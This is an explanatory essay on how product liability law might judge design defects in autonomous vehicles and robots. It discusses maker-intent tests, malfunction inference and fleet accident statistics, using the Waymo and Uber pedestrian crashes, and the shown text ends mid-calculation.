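# When flexible behaviour by autonomous software counts as a design defect

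## What a product defect is, and why flexible software is hard to judge

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects in their products. A defect is, roughly, a lack of the safety that people may expect from the product. A court can judge a kettle or a ladder by comparing it with its design, or by comparing that design with a better one. A driverless car or a warehouse robot is harder to judge because it chooses its own actions from moment to moment, and lawyers disagree about which actions reveal a defect. Most of the debate so far concerns cars.

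On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She hurried across the road in front of it, past a large Chevrolet that hid her from oncoming traffic. An empty driverless car run by the taxi company Waymo was approaching at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the American transport accident investigator, places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The road was dry and the light was good.

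Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. By Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened a defect investigation five days after the crash. Its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), concerns an earlier part of the drive, and whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was drop-off time and other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. Neither document reports a failed brake or sensor. If the car braked too late, it was because the software had chosen too high a speed for a street where a child might run out.

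### Product liability and negligence

Someone injured by an ordinary driver usually sues for negligence, which is a claim about the driver's conduct. The *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), explains that under Japanese law people are negligent if they could have foreseen the damage and breached a duty to avoid it. The care required depends on the size of the risk, the importance of the interests at stake and the attention that a reasonable person in that position would pay.

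Product liability depends on the condition of the product rather than the maker's conduct. The injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but in principle need not prove carelessness. METI says the purpose is to lighten the victim's burden of proof. An influential American formulation of 1965 holds the seller liable even if the seller "has exercised all possible care".

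In practice, negligence and strict liability claims are less distinct. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, observe that American courts have retreated from absolute strict liability and now consider reasonableness to some degree in most cases. They find a truly strict standard only for manufacturing defects, where a single item is made incorrectly. Very few disputes about software will be of that type, so someone suing over a driving program gains less from not having to prove negligence than the textbook contrast suggests.

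Courts have so far handled nearly all road accidents under negligence law. Marchant and Lindor cite a federal survey of 5,471 crashes in which the driver was the primary cause of 5,096 and the vehicle of 130. Without a driver, most of those claims lose their usual defendant. METI likewise notes that the concept of negligence assumed a person who decided or acted, and that courts will struggle to apply it where nobody did. Marchant and Lindor expected automation to reduce the number of crashes but make manufacturers liable for a larger share of those that remained.

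How much a human driver must still do depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving systems from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over while it operates within set limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Waymo classes the system in the Santa Monica car as Level 4.

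Those limits make up the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker intends the system. The domain is one thing about an automated car that its maker does write down, and it affects who pays. According to Marchant and Lindor, an owner who switches the system on in weather that the manual rules out may bear part of the blame. When the car is operating inside the domain with only passengers or nobody aboard, no driver can share the blame.

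### Three kinds of defect

Lawyers in Japan and the United States sort defects into three kinds. One kind, a manufacturing defect, is a flaw that makes one item differ from its intended design. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an American casebook for law students, reprints a Texas case about a nearly new Ford pickup whose rear axle assembly came apart. The owner blamed a flaw in the truck for his crash; Ford replied that the crash had torn the axle loose. A jury sided with the owner, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the u-bolt holding the axle differed from Ford's specifications. The court required that question partly because Texas law does not generally accept a malfunction alone as proof of a defect.

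A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, so every item built to that design has it. The same casebook gives the hypothetical example of a coffee maker with an extra-wide spout, which preserves the flavour but makes spills slightly more likely. Every unit pours as its designers intended, so a buyer who gets burnt can only argue that they should have designed it differently. In Texas, that means proving that a safer alternative design existed.

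A warning defect is a failure to give users the information they need to avoid a danger that remains in the product. Even the safest possible acid drain cleaner has this defect if its label omits the warning that mixing it with bleach releases poisonous gas.

### The legal definitions

The statutory wording is short. Japanese Law Translation's *Product Liability Act* (1994) is the government's English translation of Japan's statute. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

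The United States has no national counterpart to either. Product liability there is mostly state law, much of it made by judges, and lawyers look to a Restatement for an orderly statement of it. The American Law Institute, a membership organisation of scholars, lawyers and judges, writes the Restatements. The Institute (2025) describes them as clear formulations of the common law, addressed primarily to courts and written in the descriptive voice of a judge announcing the rule for a case. A Restatement is not itself law, as Open Casebook explains, but judges generally treat it as persuasive and sometimes adopt its rules into their state's law. The relevant volume is the products liability part of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which dates from 1998 and supersedes the 1965 formulation.

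| Text | When a product is defective | What the court considers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Product Liability Act, art. 2(2) | It has "a lack of safety which a product should normally have" | The product's characteristics, its normally foreseeable use, the time of delivery, other circumstances |
| European Union, Directive 2024/2853, art. 7 | It lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that legislation requires | All circumstances, among them presentation, design, foreseeable use, safety rules, and any ability to go on learning after sale |
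| United States, Restatement (Third), § 2 | Manufacturing: it departs from its intended design. Design: a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and its omission leaves the product "not reasonably safe". Warnings: the same, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design | For design and warnings, the foreseeable risks and what the seller could have done about them |

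Japan and the European Union apply one standard to every kind of defect and use the three kinds mainly to explain that standard. The Restatement gives each kind its own test. In a design claim under section 2, an American claimant has to point to another design that the maker could have adopted. A Japanese or European claimant has to persuade the court that the product lacked the level of safety the standard requires, and a better design is one piece of evidence among several.

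American courts do not all follow section 2 either. According to the CALI chapter, the section is controversial partly because it seems to require the injured person to propose the alternative design. Under the older consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have abolished or restricted this test in favour of a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger of a design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. The other states retain the consumer expectations test in fuller form.

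The texts also differ on whether a program counts as a product. The new European directive lists software among products. The Japanese Act covers only movables, so it applies to a robot containing a program but not to the program on its own. Both laws give the manufacturer a development risk defence, which lets it escape liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

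### Why software upsets the scheme

A factory that makes a million bolts will make some bad ones, but a company that installs a program in a thousand cars installs the same program in each. METI, citing a 2020 report by the Japanese firm Technova, notes that manufacturing defects are therefore hard to conceive of in the software of robots and similar machines. Marchant and Lindor had reached much the same conclusion in 2012, but because they expected low error rates in the production of critical components. They also thought makers would usually meet their duty to warn fairly easily, so they considered design defects the most significant category. Individual units can still have manufacturing defects in their hardware, such as a badly mounted sensor.

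Each case also matters more because many vehicles run the same software. A bad bolt affects one truck, but if the program's approach to that street in Santa Monica was a design defect, every vehicle running that generation of Waymo's system had it. NHTSA puts the number of those vehicles at about 3,067.

So the dispute moves to design, where the second difficulty is that nobody specified much of the software's behaviour case by case. A drawing can give the width of the coffee maker's spout, but not the right speed for passing a stopped Chevrolet at half past eight on a school day. Part of the software is a model that developers obtain by machine learning, which means fitting it to large amounts of example data instead of writing its rules one by one. What the car does at a given moment depends on its sensor data, the model's output, and how the rest of the program turns that output into steering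 and braking.

An older accident shows that some choices in such a system are still explicit. In March 2018 an Uber test car, with a safety operator in the driver's seat, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) rules out the car's mechanical condition as a factor. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, though its investigations do not assign legal liability. Engineers chose the braking rule, as they did the coffee spout, and could have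 chosen differently, but the failure to recognise the woman is harder to trace to any one decision.

METI's guidance describes the general problem in its chapter on warehouse robots. Because machines that run autonomously on software are "by their nature expected to exhibit flexible behavior", it is difficult to determine which behaviour departs from the required design and so lacks the safety the product should normally have. The answer depends on how the required design is specified. A specification that ruled out all collisions would make every crash a defect, even an unavoidable one, while one that only described what the trained program does would make no crash a defect. A court needs a standard somewhere between these, and the maker's documents may not contain one.

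A study group of legal and technical experts under Tadashi Otsuka, a law professor at Waseda University, did the preparatory work for the guidance. METI took public comments for about a month and published the guidance on 9 April 2026, hoping to make liability more predictable for companies that hesitate to develop or adopt AI. The guidance is not binding. It interprets existing law and creates no new rules, its cases are fictitious, and METI warns that the courts make the final decision and may not adopt its views. It is still a useful starting point, since Japan has few precedents on machines of this kind and the study group recorded where its members disagreed.

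Lawyers and engineers have proposed five main tests to supply the missing standard, and each can be applied to the car in Santa Monica. Under a test of the maker's intent, a court would ask whether the software did something Waymo had not meant it to do. Under the statistical test, it would compare how often the software causes accidents overall with how often human operation does. Under the individual test, it would ask whether the software behaved safely enough in the circumstances of this accident, usually by comparing it with a real or modelled reference driver. Under a test of reasonable alternative design, it would ask whether Waymo could feasibly, and at acceptable cost, have built software that would not have harmed the child. Under a test of public expectation, it would ask whether the car was as safe as people on that street were entitled to expect from a car with nobody in it.

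## Bugs, performance limits and the maker's intent

Under the simplest proposed test, behaviour is defective when it departs from what the maker intended. American law already applies this test to manufacturing defects, as when the Texas court asked whether the pickup's u-bolt matched Ford's specifications. With driving software, a court would first have to decide where to look for the maker's intention, and that choice can decide the case.

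### Where a court could look for intent

Software engineers call a program correct if its behaviour matches its specification, which describes what the program should do but not how. The implementation is the code that produces the behaviour. Lerch, in *All Agents Created Equal?*, uses the distinction between specification and implementation to compare an engineer's idea of an error with a lawyer's idea of a defect. The specification usually serves a broader safety goal, such as not hitting anyone. When developers train part of the program, they also supply example data and an objective, a numerical score that the training process is designed to improve. The trained model's behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters that nobody chose individually.

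The Uber crash in Tempe can be classified differently depending on the level of analysis. The car hit a woman who was crossing where there was no crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the system first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the impact but never slowed down. Investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

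| Level | What the maker intended | Did the car depart from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | The car does not hit people | Yes |
| Written specification | The car copes with the situations its designers listed, and people crossing away from a crosswalk were not among them | No. The gap is in the specification |
| Hand-written code | The car does not brake hard once a crash is unavoidable, and leaves the operator to act | No |
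| Training data and objective | The recogniser labels objects as the examples do, with as few errors as possible overall | Yes, if the examples included people pushing bicycles across open road. Otherwise probably not |
| Trained model | The model outputs whatever its parameters produce | No, unless the hardware failed |

If the intended design is the safety goal, almost every injury is a departure from it, and if it is the trained model, almost none is, so neither standard is useful. The written specification falls between the two, and American courts start there. Turner and Richardson (1999), in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability*, found that courts identify the intended design by consulting the design documents or by comparing the item with others from the same production line. Comparing copies of a program doesn't help because every copy has the same flaw. That leaves the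 documents, which for any sizeable program tend to be incomplete, inconsistent or ambiguous. Programmers also make design decisions while they write the code, and often nobody records them.

A test based on documents also gives makers a reason to write vague ones. Turner and Richardson mention a fellow software engineering student who, on hearing the legal definitions, said he would like to write a design document that his product would always satisfy. He could do this by keeping the specification so abstract that almost any product would fit it, and any claim against him would then have to be for negligence.

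### Malfunctions and insufficient performance

Vehicle engineers make a related distinction between a system that breaks and one that works as built but not well enough. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate standard for each.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It defines malfunctioning behaviour by reference to design intent, so it contains a version of the test discussed here. The malfunction may come from a random hardware fault, such as a failed sensor circuit, or a systematic fault, such as a coding error present in every car. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. Higher ratings require more rigorous development and testing.

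ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. A specification may omit a situation the car will meet, or a component may not perform well enough, as when a camera cannot pick out a dark coat at dusk. Developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They try to make known dangerous scenarios safer and to discover unknown ones, until the remaining risk is acceptable. In these terms, Uber's failure to plan for jaywalkers was an insufficiency of specification, and taking the woman for a vehicle was an insufficiency of performance, so neither was a malfunction.

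Trained models are hard to place in this scheme because they have no line-by-line specification against which to identify a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional ISO document on AI in road vehicles from December 2024, builds on both standards. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the AI component, check the quality and coverage of the training data, add safeguards elsewhere in the vehicle, and assemble the evidence into a reasoned case that the component is safe enough. This should give a court more written evidence to consider, though it will not settle whether one missed pedestrian was a malfunction. If a maker had set a minimum detection rate for children near parked cars and released a model that fell short of it, a claimant could point to a departure from the maker's written intention.

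Courts are not bound by engineering standards. METI cites two Japanese judgments from 2007. One court was willing to presume that a child seat meeting the national industrial standard had no defect in how it restrained a child. The other held that failing to meet such a standard was not itself a defect, because the standards exist to make industrial products uniform in quality.

### Why a missed detection is rarely a bug

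In one of METI's fictitious cases, a warehouse robot uses image recognition to spot workers early and slow down. A worker walks past carrying a large stepladder sideways on one shoulder, and the software does not recognise the outline as a person. METI thinks it would be difficult to call this a bug, because nobody can guarantee that image recognition will always reach the desired level of detection.

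Lerch's technical explanation is that a developer can in principle prove that a hand-written rule produces the right output for every permitted input, whereas a neural network only approximates the right output. Developers cannot test the network on every input, because a car may meet an enormous number of traffic situations and combinations of them, so they measure how often it is right. Suppose a recogniser finds 999 of 1,000 pedestrians in testing and its maker decides this is good enough. When it misses someone on the road, it is performing as its maker expected. The dispute is then whether 999 was good enough, and knowing what the maker intended does not settle it.

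Not every bug is a defect. METI accepts that complex software will never be entirely free of bugs, and it mainly counts a bug as a design defect when an important safety function fails, such as when a robot miscalculates its own stopping distance. Lerch reaches a similar conclusion from European law, where product liability concerns safety and does not require a perfect product. A bug that garbles the name of a radio station is therefore a software error but not a legal defect. Even for features that affect safety, the public cannot always expect exact answers, because some computing problems have no known exact method that finishes in a practical time.

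Treating bugs more strictly than performance limits could distort how manufacturers build their products. A known bug in a written rule is usually cheap to fix, so Lerch expects a court weighing cost against danger to rule against the maker almost every time. For a trained component, the maker may only have to show that it did enough testing. A manufacturer could then reduce its risk of liability by training a car to stop at stop signs instead of writing a rule for it. Lerch warns of a race to the bottom, and would accept approximation only where an exact solution is too expensive or computationally infeasible. Some behaviour may need explicit rules regardless of cost. German road traffic law requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a "risk-minimal" state if it could continue only by breaking traffic rules, and a trained tendency to do so might not meet that requirement.

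I expect this incentive to matter for stop signs and speed caps, which a programmer can write as rules, and much less for recognising people, where hand-written rules perform much worse than trained networks.

### Inferring a defect from the accident

Someone injured by a machine often cannot say what was wrong with it. Section 3 of the Restatement, which lawyers call the malfunction rule, allows an inference of defect without proof of a specific flaw. The claimant must show that the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and that it was not solely the result of other causes. The rule comes from negligence law, particularly an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

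The Third Circuit's federal appeal decision in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (31 August 2026) shows how narrow the rule can be. Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands when, by her account, the airbags went off for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. The airbag control module had recorded neither the deployment nor the crash. Her expert found old fault codes that he considered suspicious and proposed taking the module apart, but nobody did. The Third Circuit held that she could not use the rule because the vehicle and the module were still available for inspection, though it acknowledged that other courts disagree. It also thought her evidence was too weak even if the rule did apply, because after 14 years, three owners and several repairs, she could not show that any defect existed when Ford sold the car.

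Software would change this analysis. It does not wear out, so a claimant would have less trouble showing that a flaw was present from the start, at least if no update has intervened. The inspection requirement is a bigger obstacle, because a copy of the program nearly always survives the crash, and on the Third Circuit's reasoning its survival could rule out the inference. But the court refused Coates the inference because she could have found direct evidence by looking harder. That may not be true of a trained neural network, since an expert can have every parameter and still be unable to point to the flaw. A court should therefore hesitate before extending the decision to one.

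The other difficulty is that some kinds of accident also happen without a defect. The malfunction rule would probably cover a driverless car that accelerates into a wall in daylight, but not one that hits a child who runs out from behind a parked vehicle, because careful human drivers in sound cars sometimes do the same. Medical robots raise a similar problem. Beglinger (2019) describes a patient who relied on the rule against the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot, after an operation that the surgical team had to finish with traditional keyhole instruments. He had serious bleeding a week later and was left with lasting injuries, but surgery can cause such harm even when every machine works.

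Japanese courts can presume a defect in a similar way. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a malfunction rule for AI models within negligence law.

### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

In July 2026 Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued that a test of intent would penalize manufacturers for trying to make AI safe. Geistfeld is the Reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so his view may influence how American courts approach the subject.

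His argument starts with the definition of a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, which is also a departure from what the maker manifestly intended. Nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, so the Third Restatement defines malfunctions as departures from manifest intent too. This definition works for an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If it inflates as intended and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned.

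Geistfeld thinks AI safety measures differ in structure because developers typically code them as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". On this view, the maker intends the safe outcome, so every crash departs from that intent and counts as a malfunction. The maker is strictly liable for it, even if the system was designed with great care and nobody could have prevented the accident. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax, since only a measure that never failed would avoid it. A company that left the measure out would have no such goal and so could not be liable for missing it.

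Geistfeld's remedy is to return to section 402A of the Second Restatement, the 1965 formulation that the Third Restatement replaced. Building on work by the legal scholar Michael Green, he argues that the section rests on a kind of warranty in tort law, under which a seller answers for malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. This differs from the common assumption among lawyers that the section's drafters had manufacturing defects in mind. Unlike a contractual warranty, the tort warranty applies even if the victim did not buy from the seller, the seller disclaimed it, or the victim gave notice too late. A court applying it would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned of the inherent dangers expect some risk, so a crash alone would not prove a malfunction.

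The diagnosis depends on reading intent at a different level for each product. Geistfeld infers the airbag's purpose from its triggers and the driving software's purpose from its goal. One could equally say that the airbag's maker intended it to protect passengers, so every passenger injury would count as a malfunction. Or one could say that the software's maker intended it to brake whenever it predicted that a pedestrian would cross the vehicle's path, so many crashes would involve no malfunction. The wording of the Third Restatement also gives courts some room. Its test for manufacturing defects refers to an intended design, not an intended outcome, and an unavoidable collision is hardly the kind of accident that section 3 requires, one that "ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect".

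I still think the worry is reasonable. A trained component may have no detailed specification between the safety goal and the model, so a court determined to find the maker's intent could settle on the goal because it has nothing else to use. Applying the intent test to such components therefore risks the perfection tax, but the Third Restatement does not require courts to impose it.

The remedy works better for customers than for bystanders. The girl in Santa Monica had not hired the car or been warned about it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that under American law an effective warning goes to the people who use or oversee the product rather than to the person it harms, and that developers can shape what consumers expect through the information they provide. If warnings to passengers lowered the standard owed to pedestrians, a taxi company could limit its liability to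 pedestrians by putting a warning in its app. Courts could avoid that result by asking what pedestrians expect, but then the warning would no longer explain why pedestrians should expect some crashes. Geistfeld's approach removes the penalty on safety measures by replacing the maker's intent with public expectation, which is hard to establish for a technology that most people have never used.

### The case for calling AI errors manufacturing defects

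Other authors are less troubled by strict liability and would deliberately apply it to some software errors. This would help claimants considerably, because they would not have to propose a better design and the maker could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

Turner and Richardson argued for treating ordinary coding errors as manufacturing defects. A programmer who fails to follow the software design departs from the maker's own standard. The mistake is inadvertent, better planning at the design stage would not have eliminated it, and neither the maker nor the user knows about it. These are the usual features of a manufacturing defect. Unusually, every copy has the error, so they called it a "generic manufacturing defect". They also warned that if courts judged all software errors by a negligence standard, makers could escape strict liability by handing more safety functions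 to software. But they found no reliable way to tell a programmer's slip from a programmer's decision, and concluded that courts had no workable method of sorting software flaws into manufacturing and design defects.

Lerch compares a specification to a blueprint, so software that doesn't match its specification resembles a product that the factory built wrongly. The comparison is strongest for a component sold with a published specification that other manufacturers rely on. The German scholar Gerhard Wagner disagrees and argues that software has a manufacturing defect only when an individual unit receives a faulty copy. Lerch doubts that Wagner is entirely right but does not expect courts to stop treating bugs as design defects, and so treats them that way in the rest of the analysis.

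Herbosch extends the idea to machine learning, where the type of defect depends on how one defines the product. A broad definition includes the learning algorithm and the training process, so a flaw in either is a design flaw. On a narrow definition, the product is only the finished set of parameters and operations that turns inputs into outputs. Training data then resembles a raw material used to make the product, and bad data can cause a manufacturing defect just as bad steel can. No established case law treats training data as a raw material. Herbosch thinks the right definition may depend on the circumstances, including whether the developer or the customer did most of the training. Herbosch also does not claim that every AI error is a manufacturing defect, since an imperfect system is expected to produce an occasional wrong output, and this does not show that the system is defective.

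The argument is convincing for one type of flaw. Suppose a developer tells its labelling staff to mark anyone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, but in one batch of images they mark those people as cyclists. The batch departs from a written standard and nobody wanted the result, so the flaw is very close to a u-bolt of the wrong size. The comparison is much harder to make when the data contains no one pushing a bicycle, because deciding what to collect, or failing to think about it, is a design matter. And a model trained on accurate, varied data will still miss some pedestrians. Those misses are the typical case, and they don't depart from any blueprint.

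### Behaviour that is intended but unsafe

The intent test can also miss defects, because a maker can intend something dangerous. Lerch points out that software can match its specification perfectly and still be defective if the specification provides less safety than the public may expect.

Uber's braking rule, for example, worked as its engineers had designed it. The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before it hit the woman in Tempe. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, a feature called "action suppression" then held back any planned braking for a full second while alerting the operator. The engineers had added it to stop the car making violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, since braking hard for no reason can also cause accidents. But the feature depended on an attentive operator,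 and the NTSB listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the factors that contributed to the crash.

Tesla's 2022 recall did not involve a malfunction either, because the software was designed to roll through some stop signs. The same may be true of the Santa Monica crash. If Waymo intended its cars to pass a queue outside a school at 17 mph, a test based on the maker's intent would find no defect, even if that speed was too fast.

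## Judging the program by its overall accident rate

A court cannot tell whether 17 mph was too fast just from knowing that Waymo intended its car to pass the school at that speed. Supporters of the statistical approach would compare the software's whole accident record with that of human drivers instead of judging that choice on its own.

### How to make the comparison

An analyst first chooses which harm to count. Deaths matter most but are rare, and scraped bumpers are common but matter little, so most studies count something in between, such as crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. Some obvious measures mislead, such as the number of vehicles towed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 2,450 crashes that operators of automated cars had reported to NHTSA. A truck towed only the automated car in 791 of them and towed the other vehicle in 159. The automated cars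 had not suffered more damage, but their operators send a truck for any car that cannot resume driving itself, so the count partly reflects how companies retrieve their cars.

The analyst then divides the number of crashes by the distance driven, and the human rate has to use the same unit. Waymo, which publishes its safety record online, gives the example of two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Their rate is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's vehicle after 100 miles has done as well as those two drivers, but it looks twice as dangerous if its rate is compared with one crash per 200 miles.

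Waymo compares its crash rate with that of all human drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk and distracted ones, because it wants to measure the change from the status quo. A baseline of only sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody can calculate their crash rate without a record of how many miles they drive, and no such record exists.

Analysts also leave motorways out of the human figures if the driverless cars did not use them, because crash rates there are different. Differences in reporting are harder to correct. Operators have had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, while American drivers fail to tell the police about roughly a third of the crashes that injure someone. Waymo raises the human injury count to compensate. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and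 Riexinger (2026) instead reduced the driverless count. They read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 159 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

These choices can change the baseline greatly. Waymo puts the human baseline for San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds unreported injuries and gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and they count crashes across the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do better than the human baseline on both calculations, by 90% and 76%. But two honest experts could present baselines in court that differ by a factor of five, and that difference could decide the case for a fleet with a weaker safety record.

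### Geistfeld's argument for fleet data

Mark Geistfeld made the fullest case for the statistical approach in a 2017 article in the *California Law Review*. *Rules of the Road*, a summary NYU Law published that April, traces the idea to his study of how autonomous cars learn. The whole fleet shares what one car learns, so in effect a single driver, the operating system, guides every vehicle.

Negligence law examines one driver's conduct in one accident because every driver is different and few crash often enough to have a meaningful accident rate. Neither reason applies to a fleet of autonomous vehicles running the same software. Geistfeld concludes that when a vehicle crashes while its driving system is fully functioning, a court should judge the system's driving by the whole fleet's performance data, regardless of the circumstances of the crash. If testing before sale shows that the fleet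 is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, the manufacturer has met its duty to design a reasonably safe system.

The manufacturer must also warn consumers that some crashes will still happen. Geistfeld would again use fleet data, from which insurers can calculate an annual premium. Disclosing that premium tells buyers how large the risk is in a form they can compare with their present policy.

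Under his proposal, the manufacturer would still be strictly liable for broken hardware and programming errors, and probably for crashes caused by hackers. It could also be negligent if it designed the system to protect its customers at the expense of bystanders. He also proposes that NHTSA adopt two regulations, one on testing before sale and one on disclosing the risk, so that a company would face the same obligations in every state.

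A good reason to look at the whole fleet is that a single accident hides the trade-offs in driving rules. If a court judges Uber's braking rule only by the Tempe crash, it considers the person whom earlier braking might have saved but not the people whom needless braking might have injured. A fleet's accident rate includes both kinds of injury.

The proposal depends heavily on the words "fully functioning". A court has to separate malfunctions from ordinary driving before it consults the fleet data, and with a trained model the parties often dispute that distinction. If failing to recognise a pedestrian is a malfunction, the manufacturer is strictly liable regardless of the fleet data, but the case may depend on that data if the failure is part of the system's normal performance.

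Geistfeld's comparison also differs from the one in section 2 of the Restatement, where the question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A fleet can be three times as safe as human drivers and still lack a cheap fix that would make it four times as safe. His test fits the section best if the only practical alternative to selling the car is to keep testing it while people go on driving themselves. That may have been a fair description of the choice in 2017, but it is less convincing once a court can compare several versions of the software.

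### Why twice as safe?

No statute or Restatement contains the factor of two. If the aim were only to reduce total injuries, a fleet slightly better than human drivers would be good enough. RAND, an American research organisation, used a model to compare releasing a marginally safer system early with waiting years for a much safer one, and found that early release could prevent more harm. Waymo cites the result in reply to people who would rather wait.

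The factor of two makes more sense as a safety margin. Human crash rates are uncertain, so a fleet that seems 10% safer than human drivers may only seem so because of an error in the baseline. A factor of two allows for most errors of that size, but not for a disagreement as large as the one over San Francisco.

It also makes some allowance for the bad drivers in the average. Few people would accept a taxi driver whose main qualification was being safer than an average that includes drunk drivers. Suppose that drunk, exhausted and distracted people cause half of all crashes while driving a small share of the miles. Everyone else then crashes at roughly half the average rate, so a fleet twice as safe as the average is only about as safe as they are.

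*Ten Times Safer*, a newsletter essay, proposes a much larger margin, a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes, averaged over all the conditions in which a system may operate. The system would also have to perform at least as well as human drivers in each of those conditions. A factor of two and a factor of ten are both policy choices about how much risk the public should accept from a new technology, and a judge deciding one injury claim has little basis for preferring either.

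Two German law professors, Gerhard Wagner and Ruth Janal, reached a position close to Geistfeld's under European law. Both would decide whether a system is defective by its average performance, not by the failure of one product. Wagner argues that people and programs fail in different situations. A program may avoid thousands of crashes that tired drivers would cause, yet have one that any attentive driver would have avoided. A court that treated that one crash as proof of a defect would be condemning a program that is safer overall than human drivers. Wagner also would not measure each program against the best one available, because every maker except the market leader would then be selling a defective product.

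Under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect in all the circumstances. This test is harder to reduce to an accident rate, so fleet data can be strong evidence without proving or disproving a defect. European courts have sometimes held that the public could reasonably expect more safety than a product's statistics showed.

### How many miles are enough?

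Statisticians usually model crashes as independent events that happen at a constant average rate. If the true rate is *r* crashes per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without a crash is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a fleet must drive far enough that a crash-free record would have only a 5% chance of occurring at that rate:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3

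After *n* miles without an event, the upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

RAND applied this to traffic deaths in 2016, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and would have to do so without killing anyone. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To meet Geistfeld's standard of half the human rate, the fleet would need to drive 550 million miles with no deaths. RAND's abstract, reprinted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, gives the required distance as hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

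In 2016 this seemed almost to refute the statistical approach. Since then, Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 100 million of them in the first half of 2026. Waymo still does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

A short record can prove little about the risk of fatal crashes. In the IIHS study, human drivers on streets in the same cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the study period. Waymo's cars had none, which is almost no evidence of whether their fatal crash rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers.

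For less extreme harms there are enough events to count. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than average drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. Those figures imply 3 crashes where the human rate predicts 58. Three is a small number, and a fleet with a somewhat higher true rate could have been lucky. The upper end of a 95% interval is the expected number *m* at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

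e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6) = 0.025, so *m* ≈ 8.8

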